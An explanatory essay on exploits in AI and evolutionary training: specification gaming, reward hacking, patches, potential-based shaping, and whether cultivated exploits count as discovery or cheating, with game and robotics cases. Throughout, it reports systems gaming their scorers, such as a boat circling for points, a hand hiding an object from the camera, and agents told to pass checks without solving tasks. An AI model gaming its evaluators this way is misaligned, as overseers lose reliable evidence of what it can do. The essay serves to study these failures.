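# Cultivated exploits in AI training: creative discovery, cheating, and who judges the difference

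## What an exploit is and what it means to cultivate one

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by trial and error. A developer writes a rule that scores behaviour, the system makes a great many attempts, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. This can produce skills that nobody knows how to program by hand. It also regularly produces high scores in ways the developer never had in mind, such as when a simulated creature topples over instead of walking or a racing boat never finishes the race.

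An *exploit* is a way of scoring well that the designer did not foresee and that relies on a gap in the rules, the scoring or the environment. Calling something an exploit does not imply that it is good or bad. Developers usually remove exploits once they notice them, but sometimes they keep one, reward it, look for more, or tell the system that it may use them. People who build and study these systems disagree about when that is wise.

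### How search against a score works

In reinforcement learning, a system (the *agent*) acts inside a *training environment*, such as a simulator, a game or a software workspace, and receives a numerical reward computed by a rule called the *reward function*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. At first the agent's actions are close to random. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced a platform for training agents on computer games and websites, reported that in the standard training of the time an agent went through tens of millions of trials as it learned to repeat whatever actions had happened to bring reward. After each batch of *rollouts*, which are complete attempts at a task, the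 training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that came before high reward more likely.

Evolutionary search achieves a similar result by breeding. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare it to breeding horses for speed by mating the fastest ones. A computer copies a candidate design, makes random changes to the copies, scores them all and breeds from the best. Here the scoring rule is called a *fitness function*. For a walking robot, it might measure how far the robot gets before it falls.

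Current versions use a language model to breed computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The language model takes some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions. An *evaluator*, which is whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, then scores each version. In AlphaEvolve's case it is a fixed piece of code that runs the program, but in other settings it may be another AI model or a person. The high-scoring versions become the parents of the next round. This process closely resembles reinforcement learning. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve described it in those terms: the program is the state, an edit is an action, and the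 score is the reward. They added that the system optimises whatever the scoring code measures.

### Proxies, shaping and patches

Scoring code rarely measures what the designer wants. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore tend to train agents on the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes down a level. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a hard task learnable is called *reward shaping*. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there.

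*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming by a system in training or testing that gains reward by an unintended route. Both terms imply a judgement that the designer did not get what they wanted, but an exploit may give the designer exactly what they wanted, or something better.

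The usual response to an exploit is a *patch*, a change to the environment or the reward function that removes it. For example, in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved programs that choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. One mutated program lost the step that trimmed its list to the permitted length, but it scored well because the evaluator didn't check the length. The researchers added the check, repaired the program and ran the test again.

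Fixing one exploit can also create another. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The next winners had long, thin poles for bodies. Instead of jumping, they kicked off, fell head-first and swung their feet into the air, for scores nearly ten times as high.

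### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes one of the best-known exploits, which comes from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Scores were also practical to use, because many games on OpenAI's platform displayed them on the screen, where software could read them, while the games stored their records of success in too many different ways to read out directly.

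The trained boat went to an isolated lagoon instead of racing. It turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets again and again, with each lap timed to the moment when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way.

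An invented race with round numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that finishing takes 60 seconds and earns 1,000 points. Three targets away from the finish are worth 50 points each and reappear every 5 seconds. A boat that circles through them every 5 seconds earns 150 points a lap and completes 12 laps in a minute, for a total of 1,800 points, which is 800 more than it would earn by finishing. The boat would probably learn to circle first anyway, because a boat that steers at random will hit a target long before it completes a course.

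If each target gives points only once, and the boat, the water and the learning algorithm stay the same, the first lap still earns 150 points but later laps earn nothing. Finishing then wins by 1,000 points to 150.

A more general fix is to make the reward "potential-based". Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, and they note that shaping can change the best strategy unless it has this form. (OpenAI's own account describes the points as the game's ordinary score, but the arithmetic is the same.) The designer assigns a value Φ to every situation, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards only changes in that value. A move from situation *s* to situation *s′* earns γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is a factor that discounts later reward. If γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out,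 so a lap earns zero in total.

### Exploits of the scoring and exploits of the environment

Dharna and colleagues sort exploits into two overlapping groups. In an exploit of the scoring, the agent stays within the intended mechanics but collects reward for behavior nobody meant to encourage, as in the lagoon example. In an exploit of the environment, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or omission lets the agent skip the challenge. The first usually requires a new reward function, and the second a repair to the simulator.

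Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, ran into flaws in both his measure of success and his simulator. He scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. This was a poor measure because falling is fast even when the physics is right, and the creatures evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. With swimming creatures, the problem was the simulator, not the measure. To save computation, it calculated motion with a method that built up errors when things moved quickly, and creatures that twitched small body parts at high speed gained energy from those errors.

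Many cases don't fit neatly into either group. Researchers once trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents' results improved, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the battles. The agents were leaving the zone where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought fairly well. The team fixed this by changing the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify it under the environment, but they say they would have classified the same behaviour under scoring if the team had penalised the handover instead. The invented boat race is ambiguous in the same way, because a designer could fix it by changing the environment without changing the scoring. If the targets reappeared every 10 seconds, the circling boat's score would fall to 900 points, and finishing the race would again score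 more.

People who classify exploits also disagree in practice. One agent was supposed to learn to grasp an object with a robotic hand, and people judged its attempts on video. Instead, it placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues count this as an exploit of the scoring, because human judgement was the reward signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that uses a finer, four-level scheme, has a separate level for exploits of the evaluator, but it lists "camera-angle hacks" under the environment, alongside rewritten tests and manipulated logs.

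*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, treats the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. A flaw in the scorer is therefore also a flaw in the environment. Distinguishing flaws in the scorer from flaws elsewhere in the environment still helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an exploit was cheating.

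### Four ways to cultivate an exploit

*Cultivating* an exploit means knowingly keeping, rewarding, searching for or permitting it instead of removing it.

To *keep* an exploit is the mildest of these. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments and reported those that produced certain entangled states of light. Krenn had allowed it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three dimensions of entanglement, and believed the absolute limit was 3 × 3 = 9. The program returned a state with ten. Days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's doctoral adviser, revealed that the program had used a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. Krenn and colleagues published the idea and built on it. Whether this was an exploit depends on what counts as a rule, since the physics was sound and the program exceeded only a limit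 Krenn had assumed.

A developer can also *reward* an exploit, so that training makes it more common. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers did this with a small language model and six toy tasks. Each task had a proper reward and an additional one for a particular hack. In one task, every distinct intensifier (a word like "very") earned an extra 0.1, up to 0.3. The researchers needed a model that had learned the hacks because they were testing a way to remove such behavior.

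*Searching for* exploits means giving a system the job of finding them. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) instructed AI agents to look for ways to pass a task's automatic check without solving the task as intended. It began with more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, then searched more intensively on the 395 tasks where at least one hack had turned up. It confirmed 331 tasks as hackable, about 18% of the original set.

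The developer can instead *permit* the exploit by telling the model that it may use it. The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) range from encouraging hacking to condemning it. In the most encouraging one, the researchers asked the model to hack whenever it got the opportunity and described this as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". In the harshest, they wrote that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do such things. Permission doesn't change the scoring code. At least in inoculation prompting, the developer hopes that a model that uses an allowed exploit will not learn to be a rule-breaker.

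None of the four implies approval. The researchers who paid for intensifiers wanted to get rid of them. Krenn wanted the answer.

### One search, two kinds of result

Cultivating exploits is difficult because the same process produces both good and bad surprises. Georgiev and colleagues' system matched the best known results on most of their 67 problems and improved on them in several. In the same experiments, it also scored well by exploiting loopholes in the set-up, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of the loopholes arose because a global requirement was checked only piecemeal. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at a finite list of points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and its score won't distinguish it from a real discovery.

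Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and, at the other, Move 37, the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. They say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The score that drives the search cannot separate them, because both kinds scored highly. A person, or something a person has set up for the purpose, must therefore sort them by some other standard, and the main views on cultivation differ first over what that standard should be.

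## The view that exploits are discoveries

Some researchers treat a surprising exploit as a result in its own right, whatever the designer wanted. This view is common in artificial life, whose researchers build lifelike processes in software to study them, and in open-ended search, which uses algorithms meant to keep producing new things instead of settling on one best answer. The computer scientists Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley have done much to develop it. They argue that a developer who patches an exploit and moves on may be throwing away knowledge.

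According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers fix the bug, refocus the experiment and publish the final runs as if there had been no others. Reviewers often punish papers that depart from this convention, and many scientists think surprise is too subjective to report. People then tell the story of the bug as a joke at conferences until it is garbled or forgotten. To record these stories, the organisers asked digital evolution mailing lists for first-hand accounts, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the researchers concerned as co-authors. Lehman and Clune also helped to write the sequel by Dharna and colleagues, which extends the record to other kinds of machine learning. Of its 26 accounts, 16 were newly documented.

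### Is a glitch creative?

Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be both original and effective. The definition doesn't mention intention or foresight, so a blind process can meet it, as biological evolution regularly does. According to a leading theory, for example, feathers first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and were only later used for flight.

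A glitch usually passes the first half of the test. Whether it passes the second half depends on what it is supposed to be effective at. A circuit that Bird and Layzell described in 2002 illustrates this. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a component that produces a steady rhythmic signal, on a board of transistors and programmable switches. Engineers normally use capacitors to set the rhythm, but Bird and Layzell left them out to force the search towards an unusual solution. The fitness function rewarded producing any signal, matching a target of 25,000 cycles per second, and holding that frequency steadily.

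One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell worked out that the circuit was a radio receiver. The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal looked stable over that time.

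The circuit failed as an oscillator, and it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. It did work as a receiver, although nobody had given the search a design for an aerial or an objective that called for one. Bird and Layzell reported this as a finding that evolution in hardware can exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". The definition doesn't determine whether the circuit was effective, because that depends on whether one wanted an oscillator or wanted to know what evolution does with a circuit board.

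In other cases the glitch only improves the score. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The results revealed two faults in a model the physicists had trusted, but they were not discoveries about carbon, because no such carbon exists. Some researchers look for exploits in order to find faults like these.

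Lehman and colleagues make a similar distinction when they group their anecdotes, separating what they call "legitimate solutions" from those that subverted the experimenter's intent or exploited a bug. So even the people most sympathetic to exploits claim only that every one may be worth understanding, not that every one is a good solution.

### Falling, flipping and gliding

Karl Sims patched an exploit and kept a record of it. He had hoped that scoring land creatures on their average speed over ten seconds would produce clever limbs or snakelike movements. Instead, tall creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

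The height matters because the score depends on how far the body's midpoint travels as it falls. If a rigid column ten metres tall tips over without its base moving, its midpoint travels five metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A column twice as tall scores twice as much, and it needs no working joints.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it had already used up the energy stored in its starting posture. With this and other exploits patched, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving. The video Sims presents to the public in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which show unexpected methods of cheating.

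Antoine Cully and colleagues, who worked on the six-legged robot, did not need a patch. They wanted a robot that could recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. They first evolved a large repertoire of gaits in simulation, which the damaged robot could draw on as it tested a few in the real world. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best performer found in each. They defined the cells by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait in each cell.

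One cell required all six numbers to be zero, so no foot could touch the ground. The team assumed that the cell would stay empty, since a robot can hardly walk without putting a foot down, but the search filled it. The video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The researchers kept the gait and showed it with the others. A gait that needs no feet is clearly useful in a repertoire meant for robots with damaged legs.

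A later team removed a safeguard to see what would turn up. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with the same idea of filling cells with varied, high-scoring behaviours. For leg *i*, they measured

m_i = (1/T) Σ δ_i(s_t)

where T is the length of the trial and δ_i(s_t) is 1 if the foot touches the ground at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't. A humanoid therefore has two such numbers. One of its fast gaits was a kind of jumping, with the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%. The main score rewarded forward progress and stability and penalised the use of energy.

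Simulations of this sort normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the rule, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, and the penalties for thrashing would count against the earlier good steps. But the rule is based on the assumption that a robot on the floor can't do anything else useful.

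Batra's team told Dharna and colleagues that they wondered what would happen if they removed the rule. When they did, the humanoid immediately fell over. It then learned to push itself along with its hips in a sort of glide, holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet were off the ground nearly all the time, which the researchers had thought was impossible.

This is a good argument for switching off a safeguard at least occasionally, because no amount of training under the rule could have shown that its assumption was wrong. The glide is less impressive as a robotics result, because Batra and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation and left real robots to later work. Sliding on the hips may depend heavily on how the simulator handles friction.

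### Stepping stones

Another argument for tolerating odd behaviour is that it may lead to something useful. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a score meant to measure progress can stop a search from reaching its goal, a problem they call deception. For example, the exit of a maze might be just behind a wall, with the only way round starting by leading away from it. If robots are scored on their straight-line distance to the exit, a robot that drives up to the wall scores well. Starting along the correct route lowers a robot's score, so selection removes the robots that do it.

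Their alternative, novelty search, drops the objective. For each candidate, the algorithm records what it did, such as where in the maze it ended up. It compares that behaviour with the most similar ones it has seen and favours the candidates that differ most from them. Robots that crowd against the same wall soon stop being novel. A robot that turns into an unexplored corridor is selected to reproduce even though it is further from the exit.

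The idea came from an accident on Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing which ones have offspring. Stanley had started from a picture that looked like an alien's face. Over the generations the eyes drifted down until they looked like wheels, and Stanley soon had a picture of a car. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to start from an alien face.

Lehman and Stanley then tested the principle on virtual wheeled robots. In one maze experiment, described in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, they ran the evolution from scratch 40 times. They found that novelty search significantly outperformed a search that pursued the objective, both in navigating mazes and in getting a two-legged robot to walk.

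Supporting evidence comes from Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how a complex ability evolves, and chose the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. This ability evolved in about half of their populations, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In several cases the line of descent included harmful mutations, and in two cases a mutation had halved fitness. Those mutations nevertheless allowed a later mutation to complete the new function.

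But these results support keeping strange behaviours that score badly, whereas exploits score well. In an ordinary search, a high-scoring exploit is more likely to be an obstacle than a way past one. Once the boat in the lagoon scores more by circling than by racing, for example, training does not push it back to the course. The stepping-stone argument is therefore a poor reason to leave an exploit in a system that only maximises a score.

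This view works better for a search that keeps an archive. MAP-Elites could store the elbow-walking gait in its own cell without displacing any normal gait. Variety doesn't have to reduce quality, either. Batra and colleagues' method matched the best scores of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm while collecting a varied set of gaits. On the humanoid, its best score was more than four times that of the earlier diversity-seeking methods they compared it with.

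Novelty is itself a proxy, and an agent can exploit it too. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. It left the first room but then stayed in a spot in the starting town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

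### Surprises that experts adopted

The most famous examples come from games. In 2016 AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn early to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, recalled that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and according to Silver the idea is now part of what players know. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found human play had improved under the influence of such programs.

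Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then abandoned some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study.

Libratus, a poker program, did something similar in 2017, when it beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Noam Brown, one of its developers, said that people usually size their bets in relation to the pot. If there is $100 in the pot, they might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether it was a bluff. The professionals lost even though the developers gave them a log at the end of every day of all the hands the program had held, which is extremely valuable information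 in poker.

Strong players had known about these "overbets" but avoided them because they associated the move with bad players who go all in for no reason. After the match, overbets became much more popular in high-stakes games.

The best argument that patching loses knowledge is that a patch builds the designer's current beliefs into the environment, so the search can no longer produce evidence against them. Suppose the developers of Libratus had decided early on that a bet of 100 times the pot was silly and had capped bets at twice the pot. The program might still have played well, and nobody would have known what the cap had kept it from finding.

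However, neither Move 37 nor the overbet was an exploit in the strict sense. The aim was to win, the score measured winning, and both programs kept to the rules. Experts' understanding of good play was incomplete. These cases are good evidence that search can beat expert judgement, but they don't show that loopholes are worth keeping.

Krenn's search for quantum optics experiments comes closer, because the program found ten-dimensional entanglement where Krenn expected at most nine dimensions. Krenn had pictured each of the two crystals that served as photon sources producing one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second did, with the two possibilities in superposition. The photon paths made photons from one crystal appear to have passed through both. This made the photons' origin an additional property that could be entangled,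 which Krenn's calculation had left out.

Whenever a set-up produced an interesting entangled state, the program added the whole set-up to its toolbox as a component for later ones, so it also had stepping stones of a kind.

The consequences went well beyond one state. Krenn and colleagues generalised the trick by hand, then counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources, getting 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They found these numbers in an online encyclopaedia of number sequences, which led them to graph theory. There, the same numbers give the number of ways to divide all the links in a fully connected network into groups that each pair off every point. Physicists can now translate some questions about quantum experiments into graph theory, answer them there and translate the answers back. Several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.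 FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that writes code to tackle mathematical problems, has likewise given researchers structures to study as well as answers.

Krenn took the number seriously even though it looked like a bug. A programmer certain of the limit could easily have added a line that rejected any result above nine.

### Loopholes as a test of the algorithm

A narrower case for welcoming exploits doesn't depend on their being useful to anyone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people who develop learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given, and they use Atari games to test this. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm gets its points through a loophole. Finding one is "a good sign", because the agent has found a new way to achieve the specified objective.

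An experiment with the dungeon game NetHack fits this argument well. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to train a separate reward model, then used the reward model to train an agent. They tested the agent on a task that requires the player to reach a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed at this task, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time.

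The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it. Eating the mould makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changes at random at each step. Eventually, a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the code that checked for success counted this as success.

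Previous algorithms tested on the task had not found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their method explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game. If so, finding the loophole was a sign of a stronger search, and an algorithm that missed it may have looked better behaved only because it was weaker.

But the 40% doesn't measure whether the agent could fight its way down to the Oracle. An algorithm that fought its way there in 10% of games would rank lower on the same test, even though it was better at the task the test was named after. The argument therefore holds for a researcher who wants to know how thoroughly an algorithm searches, but not for one who uses the score to compare skill at the game. Krakovna and colleagues limit the argument in a similar way. They write that the same ingenuity becomes a problem if someone actually wants the blocks stacked, and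 that the problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can exploit a smaller mistake in the specification.

### Choosing the stories afterwards

Nearly all of this evidence consists of stories that people selected after they knew the outcome. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection. They know how many anecdotes people sent in, but nobody knows how many experiments produced no anecdote, or how many exploits only wasted time. Neither collection can therefore be used to estimate how often keeping an exploit is useful. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help, although it would measure surprise rather than usefulness.

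They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. They worry that readers will find the surprises obvious and think less of the experimenters. The same bias can also make an experimenter's decisions look wiser than they were. The days that Krenn spent on the ten-dimensional state look obviously worthwhile now that it has led to a new line of research, but he could have found only a misplaced minus sign.

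The collectors were looking for surprise rather than success, and they included many failures. Dharna and colleagues say that in the accounts preceding their chapter on science, most of the surprises were problems that the researchers had to fix before rerunning the experiment. This suggests that someone who finds a new exploit should expect to have to fix it, though it isn't a proper base rate.

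Many of the winners were also useless outside the conditions that produced them. An evolved lens system outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, because it had been relying on subtle electromagnetic coupling with them.

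Defenders of the view can reply that Thompson's chip taught engineers something even though nobody could sell it. I think this is right, but it is a reason to investigate and publish an exploit. A researcher can do both and still patch the exploit, as Sims did. Continuing to reward it in training needs a separate justification.

Some surprises hold up in the physical world. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The standard design steers gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun their way towards the light. Although spinning looks inefficient, it still worked at higher motor speeds, where the standard design could not adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with small differences between the robots, and robots that used it were less likely to get stuck in corners.

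Even a strategy that works on real equipment may be unwelcome. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. The controller amazed the physicists who ran the machine by holding the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists agreed that it had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team retrained the controller without those coils.

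## The view that the rules of the game decide

The physicists who ran the tokamak agreed that the controller's strategy worked, but they refused to allow it on their machine. Competitive video game players regularly make rulings like this, although they are often more permissive, and some of the tricks they admire most are bugs. Their practice suggests another view of exploits, in which a trick is a skill if the people who take part in the activity allow it and cheating if they don't. How odd the trick looks, or whether the game's developer foresaw it, matters much less. In this view, training an AI to perform a glitch that players allow is simply coaching.

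### What players accept

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole and could carry it there. The rules forbid that, and the golfer accepts them because there would be no golf without them. For Suits, someone who secretly drops the ball in by hand has stopped playing golf and so can't win at it.

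This explains why a method can be efficient and still worthless as play. It helps less with a bug, because the people who wrote the rules usually didn't know about it. Fred D'Agostino, in *The Ethos of Games* (1981), argued that a game also has an ethos, the shared conventions by which players and officials apply its rules. The rules of basketball restrict bodily contact, but professional players expect a good deal of it and referees don't penalize it. D'Agostino therefore distinguished what the rules permit, what they forbid but players accept, and what players will not accept. If an ethos can excuse something the rules forbid, it can presumably also determine whether something they never mention is acceptable.

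Players don't always agree on an ethos. Mia Consalvo interviewed video game players for *Cheating* (2007) and found that they disagreed widely about what counts as cheating. Some thought that even reading a guide to a game was cheating. Others accepted guides but objected to cheat codes and altered software. Others said that a player can only cheat another person, so nothing done alone against a computer counts.

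### Paying a car to slide

Trackmania is a series of racing games in which players drive against the clock and compete over hundredths of a second. A player known as Yosh has been building AI drivers for it since 2020. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* (2024), a history of such projects, describes how he taught one of his AI drivers a technique called the neo-slide.

The neo-slide lets a car keep its momentum around a corner even at low speed. The driver steers fully, lets go of the steering for a split second, then steers again while braking. People can learn this fairly easily once someone explains it. A learning algorithm that tries keys more or less at random will sometimes produce the sequence, but usually with poor timing, and a bad slide is slower than no slide. Yosh concluded that his AI had almost certainly tried neo-slides during hundreds of hours of driving, but that training had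 not reinforced them.

He therefore paid it to slide. According to The Autopian's *How A YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How To Beat Him*, the AI ordinarily earned reward for things like keeping its speed up and completing more of the course. If *p_t* stands for this ordinary reward at step *t*, a simplified version of the two reward functions is:

without the bonus: r_t = p_t

with the bonus: r_t = p_t + b·d_t

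Here *d_t* is 1 if the car performs a neo-slide at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the size of the bonus.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a good slide in a sharp corner gains 3 points of ordinary reward, a botched one loses 4, and a slide on a straight loses 1. Without a bonus, a beginner that botches its slides learns to avoid them. A bonus of 5 makes even a botched slide worth 1 point, so the car keeps sliding and gets better at it. But the bonus also makes a slide on a straight worth 4 points. Yosh's AI snaked back and forth down the straights to collect its reward, which The Autopian found hilarious.

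Once the AI had mastered the slide, Yosh removed the bonus. At first the AI continued to slide everywhere. But pointless slides now reduced its reward again, and with more training it gradually dropped them and kept the ones that helped.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are certain to leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The answer is the potential-based form γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), the general fix for the invented boat race. It works because the extra rewards along a route cancel. If γ is 1, a route from *s₀* through *s₁* to *s₂* earns

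[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term cancels, and the same happens with any number of stops. If all routes start in the same place and finish with the same potential, they earn the same extra reward, so it doesn't affect which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy.

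Yosh's bonus doesn't have this form, because a car can collect it repeatedly by sliding, straightening up and sliding again. A potential-based version would give 5 points when the car entered a slide and take them back when it came out. That would leave the best policy unchanged, but with the figures above a botched slide would still lose 4 points overall, and the beginner might never learn to slide. Yosh in effect changed the best policy on purpose, then restored it by withdrawing the bonus, which returned the reward function to its original form. The only lasting difference was that the driver knew how to slide.

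This method does not guarantee that the driver will reach the best policy. The driver could keep some useless slides, or lose the useful ones along with the rest. The theorem doesn't guarantee this either, because it concerns which policy is best, not which one a learner will find in the time available. Anyone who uses a temporary bonus therefore has to keep monitoring the learner's behavior after the bonus ends.

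Players now treat the neo-slide as an ordinary technique, and Hall of Dreams calls it essential for high-level driving on maps with many sharp turns. Earlier, in a forum thread called *Bugmania 2*, someone who had played an older Trackmania game for three years complained about its bugs, including "neo drift", which is probably the same trick. The player also described a way of saving a second at the finish. Another player replied that the finish trick wasn't a bug, because that was how the block was built. If the ethos decides, the slide became a skill when enough players treated it as one, and Yosh was teaching his AI to drive well.

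### Glitches and records

Yosh later made a glitch itself the training goal, in a video called *AI Learns to Exploit a Glitch in a Racing Game*. One of Trackmania's many glitches is the "noseboost", in which a car rides on its nose and picks up far more speed than it could on its wheels. igntuL (2021), in *[TAS] E01-Obstacle in 23.10 (-20.47) by JaV & igntuL & ins*, describes how three players built a run around this glitch with software that let them refine their inputs. After about 42 hours of nearly continuous work, they had a run in which the car flew straight towards the finish. It took 23.10 seconds, compared with 43.57 for the best run by ordinary driving.

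In 2025 Yosh tried to beat the human record on A01, the first track in Trackmania, with an AI. A player called Eddie had held the record of 23.79 seconds for two years. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* reports that Yosh's AI matched the target time set by the game's developer after more than 3,000 attempts, and after 400 hours was consistently within hundredths of a second of Eddie's time. It eventually finished in 23.75 seconds.

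Yosh then began to add tools. The AI could change its inputs only 20 times a second, which was too coarse for the ideal drift angle, so he gave it a helper that set the angle automatically, and it reached 23.72. He also trained the AI on separate sections of the track, kept the best pieces, and used brute-force search to look for oddities the AI had missed. The search found a slightly misaligned seam in the road. A car that hits the seam correctly pops up just enough to start the downhill jump early and with a lot of speed. With this trick the AI reached 23.64. In August 2025 a player called Rollin improved the human record to 23.78.

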